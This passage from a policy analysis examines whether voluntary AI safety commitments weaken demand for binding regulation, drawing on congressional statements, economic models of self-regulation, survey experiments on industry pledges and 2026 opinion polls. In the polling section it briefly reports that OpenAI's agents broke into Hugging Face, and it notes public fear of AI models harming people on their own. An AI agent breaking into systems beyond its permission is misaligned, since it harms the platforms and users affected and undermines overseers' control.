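The same suspicion applies to voluntary commitments. Trump drew up the 2026 accord with some of the world's richest companies, and small developers have no vote in the meetings where the signatories will discuss standards. If those standards later become law, a possibility raised in the accord, start-ups will face rules that their largest competitors helped write.

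### Party lines and requests for more promises

Democrats generally favour heavier regulation than Republicans, but members of Congress are "all over the map" even within their own parties (Touchberry, 2026, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*). Hawley has argued for compulsory testing longer and more bluntly than most Democrats. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and in September 2026 its two lead sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A day later, Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked an AI "kill switch" bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*).

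Democrats also differ among themselves. In a May 2026 op-ed titled *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, California congressman Sam Liccardo criticised the Trump administration's "whiplash-inducing approach" of first proposing to penalise states with AI safety rules without offering a federal substitute, then suggesting vetting models before release, and then quickly backing away.

The president's party matters less than one might expect in this small set of statements. Blumenthal called a Democratic president's commitments insufficient in 2023, and Hawley said in 2026 that a Republican president's order did not go far enough, though each praised the measure first. However, only Trump and Johnson, both Republicans, spoke as though voluntary promises might be enough for now, and they were speaking about an agreement their own side had just made.

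Legislators who want binding rules also keep asking companies for voluntary commitments. In December 2025, Schatz and Britt wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and two makers of companion chatbots, Luka and Character.AI. They asked the companies to commit to timely and consistent safety disclosures whenever they released a model, and to long-term research on how chatbots affect users' emotional wellbeing. The senators compared the disclosures to nutrition labels, according to the Office of Sen. Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025). James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, and Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also signed. Nine months later, Schatz asked on the Senate floor why anyone would expect such companies to regulate themselves.

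The two positions are compatible. A senator can send a letter without a committee, a majority or the Speaker's consent, and critics can quote a company's refusal of a modest request. A company that agrees may publish information that would otherwise have stayed private, but its lobbyists can then point to one more promise when a bill comes up. Britt seems to have seen no need to choose, since around the time of the letters she also joined Hawley in introducing a bill to protect minors from AI chatbots.

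## Formal models of how voluntary promises and threats of law interact

Since the 1990s, economists have modelled how firms forestall laws, mostly laws on pollution. They assume a firm that fears a costly law may do something cheaper first, so that fewer people press for the law. They use the models to study when forestalling is worth the firm's money and whether it leaves the public worse off. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tests the idea of forestalling in experiments on voters, activists and officials.

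### When a pledge pays

Suppose a law would cost a firm L and has probability p of passing. A pledge costs the firm c and lowers that probability by d. Without the pledge, the firm expects to lose p × L. With it, the firm expects to lose c + (p − d) × L. The pledge therefore pays if

d × L > c,

or in words, if the fall in the probability of a law, times the cost of that law, exceeds the cost of the pledge.

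In an illustrative example, a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 0.6 probability of passing, so the firm expects to lose 60. A weak pledge, such as publishing a safety policy, costs 20 and lowers the probability by 0.3. A strong pledge, such as admitting outside inspectors, costs 35 and lowers it by 0.4. The firm chooses the weak pledge because its net gain is 10, compared with 5 for the strong one. Politicians can change this choice by influencing how much weight people who might demand a law give each pledge.

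| What politicians do | Fall in probability (weak, strong) | Net gain (weak, strong) | Firm's choice | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both pledges | 0.3, 0.4 | 10, 5 | Weak pledge | 0.3 |
| Discredit only the weak one | 0.1, 0.4 | −10, 5 | Strong pledge | 0.2 |
| Discredit all pledges | 0.1, 0.2 | −10, −15 | No pledge | 0.6 |

Senator Schatz's argument about stock market listings applies to any promise a company might make, so it belongs in the bottom row. Senator Warner's 2023 letters, which listed what the commitments lacked, are closer to the middle row. On these numbers, a politician who cares only about passing a law should discredit every pledge, but doing so leaves a 40% chance of neither a law nor a pledge. Discrediting only the weak pledge gets the public better safeguards immediately but gives the lowest chance of a law.

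The condition also shows why some promises are attractive to companies. A promise to continue existing work, as OpenAI's promise of outside red-teaming partly was, costs almost nothing, so it is worth making even if it lowers the chance of a law by only one percentage point. If the law had only a 15% chance of passing, no pledge could save the firm more than 15, and even the weak pledge would cost more than it saved.

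### Where the fall in probability comes from

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model consumers who want stricter rules but must bear the cost of a political campaign before they can influence the government. Firms can keep these consumers out of politics by restraining themselves first, so that a law would add too little to justify the campaign. This form of deterrence makes consumers better off, whereas in ordinary models of competition an established firm deters a newcomer by making the market less profitable for it.

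Suppose, again for illustration, that a law would be worth 50 to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 30, leaving 20. If firms volunteer measures worth 25, the law would add only 25, so the campaign would no longer be worthwhile. Consumers end up with 25 instead of 20. Forestalling a law can be good for the public in such models because firms have to offer consumers at least as much as the campaign would have left them.

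The result depends on consumers knowing what the measures are worth. If they believe the measures are worth 25 when the true value is 5, they stay at home and end up with 5. Consumers could plausibly make this mistake when promises are as secret as the August 2026 framework.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose, which they measured by membership of conservation groups. This supports the first half of the theory, but growing membership could also mean more customers and neighbours ready to embarrass a polluter. The finding also doesn't show whether the cuts prevented any laws.

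### Bargaining under a threat

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a negotiation between a regulator and a firm over how much pollution the firm will cut. Both know that a legislature may act if they fail to agree. A voluntary agreement can be cheaper than a law because the firm can choose its own methods. Their companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), shows that with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists.

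How much a firm will accept in a voluntary agreement depends on the threat of a law. A firm facing a 60% chance of a law that would cost it 100 would accept an agreement costing up to 60, but only up to 20 if the chance were 20%. Segerson and Miceli find that firms generally agree to larger cuts when a law is more likely, and that a strong enough threat can, but need not, lead to the level of cuts that is best for society. On this view, politicians who say that promises prove the need for a law may get better promises.

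Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, find that a stronger threat of regulation increases voluntary action only up to a point. In their model, firms first decide whether to adopt clean technology. A regulator then decides whether to propose a pollution tax, which takes effort and may fail in Congress. If proposing the tax takes a great deal of effort, firms need to do little or nothing to prevent it. As the required effort falls, firms must do more to prevent the proposal. Eventually, doing enough would cost firms more than it saves them, and voluntary action drops abruptly to zero. Partial action is never worthwhile in this model because firms that fail to stop the proposal gain nothing from having acted early.

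The two models differ because of who moves first. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the regulator can offer not to pursue a law in return for a set level of effort. In Lyon and Maxwell's, firms act first, without a deal, and can only hope that they have done enough. Pressure for a law is therefore more likely to produce a strong pledge if officials can say what would satisfy them and keep their word. The AI companies dealt directly with the White House in 2023 and 2026, but a president can't promise that Congress won't pass a law, and one Congress can't bind the next.

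### Activists, regulators and delay

Activists can also put pressure on companies without waiting for a legislature. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model a game between a firm, an activist and a regulator. At any moment the firm can regulate itself, the regulator can impose rules, or the activist can start a boycott and later call it off. Public rules cost money to administer, so the regulator prefers the firm to act first.

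That preference causes delay. The regulator waits in case the firm regulates itself, while the firm waits in case the regulator never acts. When there is an active regulator, the option of self-regulation benefits the firm and harms the activist. Without one, the option harms the firm and benefits the activist, because the firm restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott. The 2015 version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation* adds that a boycott makes self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator, but makes public regulation more likely when there is one.

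Self-regulation is permanent in this game, but AI companies can rewrite their safety frameworks. A government that waits for them to act may therefore get commitments they later withdraw, so delay could do more harm than the model implies.

In *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018), Egorov and Harstad explain that boycotts work best where customers have close substitutes. During Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell's plan to sink an oil storage tank in the Atlantic, sales at Shell stations in Germany fell by 40% at one point. Egorov and Harstad expect few boycotts and a larger role for the regulator in concentrated industries. Frontier AI is hard to classify because it has only a handful of developers, but a chatbot user can switch to a rival in minutes.

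### An AI race with binding promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies a different kind of model directly to AI, one with no legislature, so companies have no law to forestall. It compares penalties for all unsafe work with penalties for unsafe work only by developers that promised to work safely.

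Two developers race for a large prize. Each either takes safety precautions in every round or never does. Precautions cost money and slow the work, so a developer that skips them moves s times as fast. A disaster may then wipe out everything that the careless developer has gained, with probability r. The authors place these races in a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. The outcomes fall into three zones:

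- If r is below 1 − 1/s, the developers do better collectively by skipping precautions, and they skip them.
- If r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), they would do better collectively by taking precautions, but competition leads them to skip them.
- If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), they take precautions without any outside pressure.

In the paper's main examples, s is 1.5 and the boundaries are at about 33% and 78%. Only the middle zone needs governing. A harsh penalty on all unsafe work that costs little to impose also deters risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where it counts as useful innovation in the model. In the paper, this is called over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by penalising only the races in the middle zone, but it would need to know the risk of a new technology in advance.

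Their alternative lets developers agree in pairs to take precautions. If one breaks the agreement, the other party or an outside institution slows the violator down as a penalty. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but in much of the middle zone, the developers that do best take precautions only when their rival has signed too. These agreements reduce unsafe work in the middle zone more than penalties alone do, and they interfere little in the low-risk zone. When penalties are inefficient, however, some developers sign and then cheat.

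Although joining is voluntary, the agreements are binding, and Han and colleagues suggest enforcing them with legal contracts. Their results do not support relying on the 2026 accord, because it states no penalty for breaking it. The results are more encouraging for an agreement like the pacing pact that the three state legislators proposed, provided that somebody could punish a company for breaking it.

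The finding about over-regulation also rests on the questionable assumption that in a disaster the careless developer loses its winnings and no one else is harmed. This is why a one-in-four chance of disaster can count as a risk worth taking in the model. If the model included harm to the public, the low-risk zone would be smaller and might disappear, along with much of the case against penalising all unsafe work.

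### One firm or many

The forestalling condition treats an industry as a single firm. Suppose instead that five firms each face the law that costs 100, and that each firm's weak pledge lowers the law's probability by 0.06. If all five sign, the probability falls by 0.3 and each firm gains 10, as before. But a firm that refuses while the others sign saves the 20 that the pledge costs and loses only 6 from the higher chance of the law. Every firm has this incentive, so none may sign. A White House ceremony can help because it makes a company's absence conspicuous.

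*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows that an agreement can succeed despite free-riding. In its example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. A regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 to 16 and threatens a tax if the firms miss that target.

| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 joins** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
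| **Firm 1 refuses** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

The first number in each cell is Firm 1's profit after any tax. Each firm would prefer the other to make the whole reduction. But if the other refuses, a firm earns 84 by meeting the target alone and only 64 by paying the tax. One firm therefore joins, the other free-rides, and the regulator still gets the full reduction. With a stricter target of 12, the lone participant would earn 36, no more than under the tax, so both might refuse.

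This works because one firm's extra cuts make up for another's pollution. Many AI risks can't be offset this way. If a thief steals one company's model weights, better security at the other companies doesn't recover them. An AI agreement may therefore fail if one careless company stays outside it, even if all the others keep their promises.

### Threats that legislators can carry out

The threat of a law gives firms a reason to make a pledge only if legislators would pass the law without the pledge but not with it. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, firms take no voluntary action if a law has no chance of passing. Yet governments often announce voluntary programmes in those conditions. After industry lobbying defeated President Clinton's proposed energy tax in 1993, his administration turned to subsidies and voluntary programmes to cut greenhouse gases. Officials at the US Environmental Protection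 Agency told Lyon and Maxwell that they typically used such programmes when they had no legal power to demand more. Companies joined for technical help and good publicity.

A signed pledge is therefore weak evidence that a company feared a law. On the day of the 2026 accord, Trump promised not to support guardrails on AI, which made a new federal statute look less likely. The six executives may have signed because the promises required little of them and brought good publicity. They may also have feared further export controls or the bills that senators were drafting.

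Companies can also lobby to make a law less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the probability of a law depends on a contest between green and polluter lobbies. Suppose the firm in the earlier example could spend 15 on lobbyists to lower the probability by 0.3. It would choose this over the weak pledge, which costs 20 for the same effect, and the public would get no safeguards.

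### Companies that want a law

These models mostly assume that a law hurts the firm, which may not be true for AI companies if a federal law preempts state rules. If the federal law costs a company 100 but frees it from state rules that cost 70, its net cost is only 30. Making the law less likely through the weak pledge is then worth 9 to the company, less than half of what the pledge costs. If the state rules cost 120, the company gains from the federal law and would not want to forestall it. A company might also want a law that forces its competitors to pay for the same tests, as Schumer suggested in 2023.

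A pledge can still benefit such a company by influencing what the law contains. In the earlier example, the law costs the company 100 and has a 60% chance of passing. If a pledge costing 20 leads Congress to codify the company's own practices, and this reduces the cost of the law to 60, the company saves an expected 24 and comes out 4 ahead, even though the law is as likely to pass as before. Lyon and Maxwell considered whether early action might pay by weakening a later tax and found that in their model it did not. But their regulator sets the tax to maximise social welfare. A legislator who asks companies which rules they can live with, as Senator Tillis proposed on the day of the accord, gives them much more reason to write pledges that could shape the statute.

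## Experiments on whether voluntary action weakens demand for law

A pledge can forestall a law only if it makes someone less supportive of that law. Researchers can test part of this by telling people about a pledge and then asking whether they still want the government to act. The most detailed evidence comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, which reports experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and officials. Some other experiments point the opposite way. None of these experiments tests a promise by an AI company, though surveys about AI offer indirect evidence.

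### Pledges on tuna, cars and plastic

*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) gives the full wording of the questions, which asked about six possible laws. Five were bans on selling bluefin tuna, on genetically modified foods, on insecticides called neonics, on plastic packaging for food and drink, and on wind turbines in places where birds might be at risk. The sixth would require all new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020.

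Each question began with short arguments for and against the law. For bluefin tuna, respondents read that stocks were very low but that a ban on sales would put many people in fishing and restaurants out of work. They then said whether the government should impose the ban. Next they read about a strong or weak pledge made by either all the companies in the industry or half of them. In the strong version, fishing companies agreed to stay out of 40% of the waters where bluefin live, and in the weak version 20%. Respondents answered the question about the ban again. Finally, the researchers switched the number of companies from all to half, or the reverse, and asked a third time.

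The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the strongest support for the law. The table shows how far support fell after people read about each kind of pledge. Each range covers the separate estimates for the first, second and third law that people considered.

| Group | Size and date | All companies, strong pledge | All companies, weak pledge | Half the companies, strong or weak |
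|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 2,374, late 2013 | 20–21 points | 13–16 points | 1–3 points |
| People who had signed a climate petition | 1,722, February 2014 | 17–19 points | 10–13 points | About 0 |
| Government officials | 923, autumn 2015 | 11–12 points | 7–10 points | About 0 |

A weak pledge by the whole industry had roughly half to four-fifths of the effect of a strong one, even though some of the weak pledges offered very little. A promise that every car would get 40 miles per gallon was close to the average that manufacturers already had to meet, and free training for farmers in the safe use of neonics went only slightly beyond the labels that federal regulators required. The 1,708 members of the public whom the researchers surveyed in April 2014 also became less supportive of laws after reading about pledges, and they did not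 distinguish between strong pledges and weak ones. A company that cares only about forestalling a law therefore has little reason to promise much.

Malhotra (2019) describes simulations that turn these shifts in opinion into political outcomes. Without a pledge, the side that wanted regulation dominated in 68% of cases. That share fell to 16% after a weak pledge by the whole industry and to 4% after a strong one. Shifts of 10 or 20 points can produce drops this large because they can easily turn a majority into a minority when opinion is closely divided. The simulations don't show how likely a legislature is to pass a bill, which also depends on lobbying and on who controls the agenda.

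Asking people the same question twice might change their answers, because they may guess that the researchers expect them to change their minds. Malhotra and his co-authors checked this in March 2018 with two more experiments, one on neonics (2,016 people) and one on tuna (2,012). Some people gave their opinion both before and after reading about a pledge, and others only afterwards. The pledges had about the same effect on both groups.

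### How many companies have to join

The 2017 working paper version of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reported that pledges reduced demand for laws "only when nearly all companies" in an industry joined. The published abstract says the effects were strongest when all companies joined. The published wording fits the data better. Pledges by half an industry appear ineffective in the table partly because many respondents had just read about a pledge by the whole industry, and half looked poor by comparison.

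The researchers also calculated the results using only the first pledge each person saw for the first law, before they had another pledge to compare it with. Here, pledges by half the industry lowered support by 6 to 8 points among Audubon supporters, 3 points among petition signers and 4 points among officials. These results are probably a better guide to real politics, since people rarely see a partial pledge alongside a complete one. Participation still mattered more than content: among Audubon supporters, going from half the industry to all of it added 10 or 11 points to the effect, while going from a weak pledge to a strong one added only 1 or 2.

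A second sample of 608 officials, surveyed in October 2016, shows where the effect of participation comes from. The researchers varied the share of companies in five steps. These are the results from the first pledge that officials read about on each law:

| Share of companies that joined | Fall in officials' support for the law |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points |
| 55% | 2 points |
| 75% | 4 points |
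| 95% | 8 points |
| 100% | 14 points |

Raising participation from 95% to 100% of companies added 6 points, more than raising it from 50% to 95%. Officials may have reasoned that a single fleet outside the agreement could keep catching the tuna the others left. They may also have found the word "all" reassuring without thinking much about it.

These officials are an imperfect guide to Congress. About 6% of those invited completed the 2016 survey. Of those who did, 80% worked in local government and only 6%, or around 36 people, worked at the federal level. The researchers' lists also included staff as well as elected members. In the 2015 sample, which had about 100 federal respondents, the effects did not vary much by level of government. Still, town councillors answering a survey do not face the pressure from donors and party leaders that senators do.

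### When corporate action raises support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested two opposite predictions. When companies change their practices, people may want a law less because the private sector seems to be dealing with the problem, or more because the change prompts them to see the issue as one that needs regulation. In two studies, Dana and Nadler measured support for laws that would require politically contested practices like cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry.

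Researchers found that announcements of corporate changes could increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. An average across all voters could therefore hide shifts in different directions among political groups. The researchers suggest that legislators might cite companies' endorsements when informing the public about an issue. Politicians who call the AI commitments a first step towards law are already doing something similar.

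The two sets of experiments concerned different kinds of law. Malhotra and his co-authors asked about laws that went far beyond the pledges. After food companies promise to use 70% recycled plastic, a ban on plastic packaging would still be expensive but would solve a smaller problem. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what companies had already begun to do. Once large egg producers have gone cage-free, a law that makes the others follow costs less than it would have before, and nobody can easily argue that it is impossible to obey. The same pledge could therefore weaken support for a strict law while strengthening support for a law that makes the pledge mandatory.

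What people already know could also matter. In the experiments on tuna and plastic, everyone read about the problem before reading about the pledge, so they had little left to learn from the pledge. A supermarket's announcement about how hens live may show people who have never thought about the issue that many others consider it a problem. This would explain why corporate action raised concern in one setting and not in the other, but confirming it would take an experiment that varied how much people knew beforehand.

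Officials may instead respond to a company's good behaviour with stricter requirements. Dana and Nadler cite earlier theoretical work in which regulators demand more from firms that "signal green", presumably because those firms have shown that they can comply cheaply. They also cite a model in which a firm exceeds legal requirements to bring about a stricter law that will cost its rivals more.

A Swiss study by Dennis Kolcava and co-authors, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), supports the prediction that pledges weaken demand for law. It concerns how companies treat people and the environment in other countries, where their home government's rules usually don't apply. The researchers built the study around a national referendum, so they asked about a choice voters actually faced. As the title indicates, they found that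 voluntary action can reduce public pressure for regulation, though some pledges may not.

### What happens when critics attack a pledge

Opponents of voluntary commitments often say that companies only want to look responsible. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested how effective this kind of criticism is. (Greenwashing means presenting a business as greener than it is.) In the experiment, 2,112 people representative of Swiss voters each read about one of two industries. According to the *Online Appendix for 'Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation'*, one introduction said that the Swiss Parliament was discussing how to reduce the use of disposable plastic products such as packaging and cups.

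Accusing firms of greenwashing made people's attitudes more negative, including their views on profits and environmental protection, but changed their policy preferences only modestly. Kolcava concluded that short-term changes in public support for regulation were unlikely to restrain companies.

This is the closest available test of Senator Schatz's argument that companies preparing to sell shares won't restrain themselves. If AI is similar, the argument may make people distrust the companies without much increasing their support for a law. Representative Gottheimer's complaint that some developers will refuse to cooperate however well the others behave is about participation, which had a large effect in the American experiments. A politician who wants a law may therefore gain more support by naming the companies that haven't signed than by questioning the motives of those that have. This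 is only a guess from two studies with different questions in different countries, and nobody has compared the two arguments directly.

### Government or company rules for AI

The most relevant recent study of AI is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented options that differ in several features, as they might choose between two flats with different rents, sizes and locations. Researchers combine the features at random, so over thousands of choices they can calculate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick an option.

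Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three respects:

- whether their purpose was to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation;
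- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation;
- whether it would apply at the national or the international level.

People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). They preferred government to technology firms by only around 3 points. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. When the proposals were about AI at work, people had no clear preference between government and firms.

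Respondents chose whichever proposal came first on the screen about 56% of the time, so the order of the proposals made nearly four times as much difference as who would write the rules. Random assignment keeps this bias from distorting the 3-point estimate, but the comparison shows how weak the preference was.

The preference also grew during the survey. Compared with the first group of questions, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. If it averaged about 3 points across all three groups, it must have started at perhaps a point or less. People may have formed a view only as they compared more proposals. A voter who hears one news item about a pledge has made far fewer comparisons.

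Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to the market, differs from what citizens want, including Americans. Their evidence is strong on safety but much weaker on who should make the rules. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated proposals separately, so many respondents would apparently accept rules from either source.

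The experiment also didn't compare a law with a voluntary promise. Respondents learned who would develop "the proposed regulation" but not whether anyone would enforce it. Some may have imagined firms writing binding standards, and others something like the 2026 accord. Researchers asking about the accord would need to tell respondents that companies face no penalty for breaking it.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people on the left were not significantly more likely than people on the right to prefer government rules. Party cues may still have an effect. The researchers measured ideology rather than party loyalty, by asking about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and they didn't attach a politician's name to any of the proposals.

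### Trust in AI companies

A pledge might also weaken demand for a law indirectly, by making people trust the companies more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. It measured trust in the industry by asking whether people trusted AI companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators could control all its current and future versions.

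People who trusted the industry more were less likely to support slowing down AI development, even after controlling for demographics and for trust in government and in the technology itself. On a seven-point scale, an increase of one standard deviation in trust in the industry (1.8 points) was associated with about 0.4 points less support for a slowdown. Also controlling for how dangerous people thought AI was reduced this to about 0.2 points, and the link between trust in the industry and support for banning advanced AI disappeared. Perceived risk predicted support for both policies much better than trust in the industry did.

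These are correlations, so they can't show that raising trust would lower support for a law. People who dislike regulation may trust companies more as a result, or general optimism about technology may produce both attitudes. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. The two findings are compatible, because someone who trusts OpenAI could accept safety tests but oppose a slowdown or a ban. If a pledge reduces support for regulation by raising trust, it may protect companies mainly from the most drastic proposals.

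People who trusted government more were more supportive of both a slowdown and bans, the opposite of the pattern for trust in companies. A politician who praises a voluntary agreement between companies and the White House might raise both kinds of trust, and the effects would then partly cancel out.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023 to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the answer to one question depends on the answers to others. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they considered the European Union's planned AI rules appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Whether people think rules are adequate seems to matter for AI as it does for tuna, but the Germans were judging a proposed law and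 might judge a company's promise quite differently.

### Whether the environmental findings carry over to AI

Voters probably find AI pledges at least as hard to judge as environmental ones. In the American experiments, members of the public reacted in much the same way to weak and strong pledges, even though these contained simple figures such as the percentage of recycled plastic. Each person saw only one figure for each law, so they had nothing to compare it with. Most people have even less basis for judging whether an internal audit team or a committee of directors would make an AI model safer. Malhotra wrote that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective" and that independent bodies might need to audit companies and publish their findings, and both points apply to AI too.

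However, the experiments asked people to suppose that companies would keep their promises, so respondents didn't have to wonder whether fishing companies would secretly return to the protected waters. A voter who knows about AI companies' mixed record on the 2023 commitments may discount their next pledge. An experiment on AI could test this by telling some people about the audit of the 2023 commitments before they read about the 2026 accord.

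Because full participation has such a strong effect, the accord is less likely to forestall a law without Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign it. In the experiment on officials, a pledge by 75% of companies had less than a third of the effect of a pledge by all of them. But voters rarely know how many companies an industry contains. Trump could truthfully say that leading AI companies had signed the accord, and an opponent could truthfully list well-known companies that hadn't. The experiments suggest that voters might respond quite differently to these two descriptions.

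AI bills also vary in how far they go beyond the pledges. A bill requiring an outside auditor and a board committee would codify the accord, like the laws in Dana and Nadler's studies, so the accord might increase support for the bill. Requiring a licence for every new frontier model would go much further, as the bans on tuna and plastic did, and the accord might make that less popular. Politicians who want codification therefore have a reason to praise the companies' promises, while those who want licences have a reason to point out gaps in them. Senator Warner's 2023 letters included both praise for the promises and criticism of their gaps.

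Public attitudes may also have become harder to change. The American experiments took place between 2013 and 2018 and covered issues that many respondents had probably thought little about, such as neonics. By late 2026, Americans had heard a great deal about AI, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Perceived risk is closely tied to support for restricting AI, so a frightening incident could easily outweigh a reassuring pledge. The environmental pledges also came from companies alone, whereas Trump signed the accord, so some voters will judge it by what they think of him.

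### An experiment on frames, parties and pledges

There appears to be no published experiment that varies how a politician describes an AI company's pledge, or that tests party cues on voluntary AI commitments. The closest evidence shows that wording can matter in a message about AI that doesn't mention a pledge. According to Bullock and colleagues, Heinrich and Witko found in 2024 that describing AI automation as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

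We can't tell from real events alone why support for a law changed. When Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", voters learned at the same time that a pledge existed, that he thought it was working and that a Republican president supported it. If Republican support for an AI law then fell, any of these could be the reason.

An experiment could separate them with thirteen randomly assigned groups. One group would read a short description of the risks from AI and nothing about a pledge. The other twelve would also read that leading developers had agreed to hire outside auditors. Each of the twelve would see a different combination of one of four descriptions of the agreement (neutral, a first step towards law, a sufficient substitute for law, or proof that a law is needed) and one of three speakers (a Republican senator, a Democratic senator, or a commentator with no stated party). Everyone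 would then say how strongly they supported the same bill.

| Question | Groups to compare |
|---|---|
| Does the pledge itself change support for a law? | No pledge, against the neutral description from the commentator |
| Does the frame change it? | Different descriptions from the same speaker |
| Does the speaker's party change it? | The same description from a Republican and a Democrat, separately for each party's voters |
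| Does a frame work better from one party? | The difference between two frames when a Republican uses them, against the same difference for a Democrat |

Such an experiment would need a large sample. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 565 people in each group, or roughly 7,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. Comparing frames would take fewer people, since researchers can combine responses across the three speakers, but comparing Republican and Democratic voters would take more.

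The experiment could also vary the bill, with half of the respondents judging one that codified the pledge and half judging one that required a licence for each new model. If the explanation above correctly reconciles the earlier studies, the pledge should raise support for codification and lower it for licensing. After judging the bill, respondents could say how serious they thought the risks were, how much of the problem the pledge would solve and whether they expected companies to keep it. Their answers would help show whether the pledge had reassured or alarmed them.

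Researchers could use real statements for some of the messages. Gottheimer and Senator Hawley, from different parties, responded to Trump's June 2026 order with much the same argument, so an experiment could truthfully attribute it to either of them. A Democrat who had recently called voluntary commitments sufficient would be harder to find, and researchers would probably have to invent one and tell participants afterwards. Participants wouldn't already like or dislike an invented senator, which is an advantage, but it also means the experiment would probably understate the effect of a cue from Trump. A second survey a month later would show whether the effects last, which matters because a bill can take a year or more to reach a vote.

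## What opinion polls show

When Trump and the six executives signed the accord on 29 September 2026, most Americans were worried about AI, wanted the government to regulate it and distrusted the people who run AI companies. But AI ranked low among the issues voters said they cared about. These attitudes don't always go together. Someone can fear AI but oppose a law because they doubt officials could write a good one, or support compulsory safety tests but never think about them when voting.

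### Concern about AI

The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%). In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

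Concern about AI grew quickly in 2025 and early 2026 and then levelled off, at least on one measure. In March 2026, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the share was 53%. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two surveys. This was one of the year's most alarming incidents, but it had no visible effect on the answer. People may not have thought that a break-in at a software platform would much affect their daily lives.

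Other trends are harder to read because pollsters offer different answer options. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, and 64% said "too quickly", according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too quickly" was 75% in February and about 65% in September. Concern about the pace of AI therefore held steady if the undecided are counted, but fell if they are excluded.

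### Support for binding rules

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This is probably the best measure of support for a binding rule that autumn, because the question described a requirement and included a possible drawback.

A larger share, 91%, thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, but the question did not define "guardrail". Both people who consider the accord sufficient and people who want a licence for every new model could therefore agree. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*.

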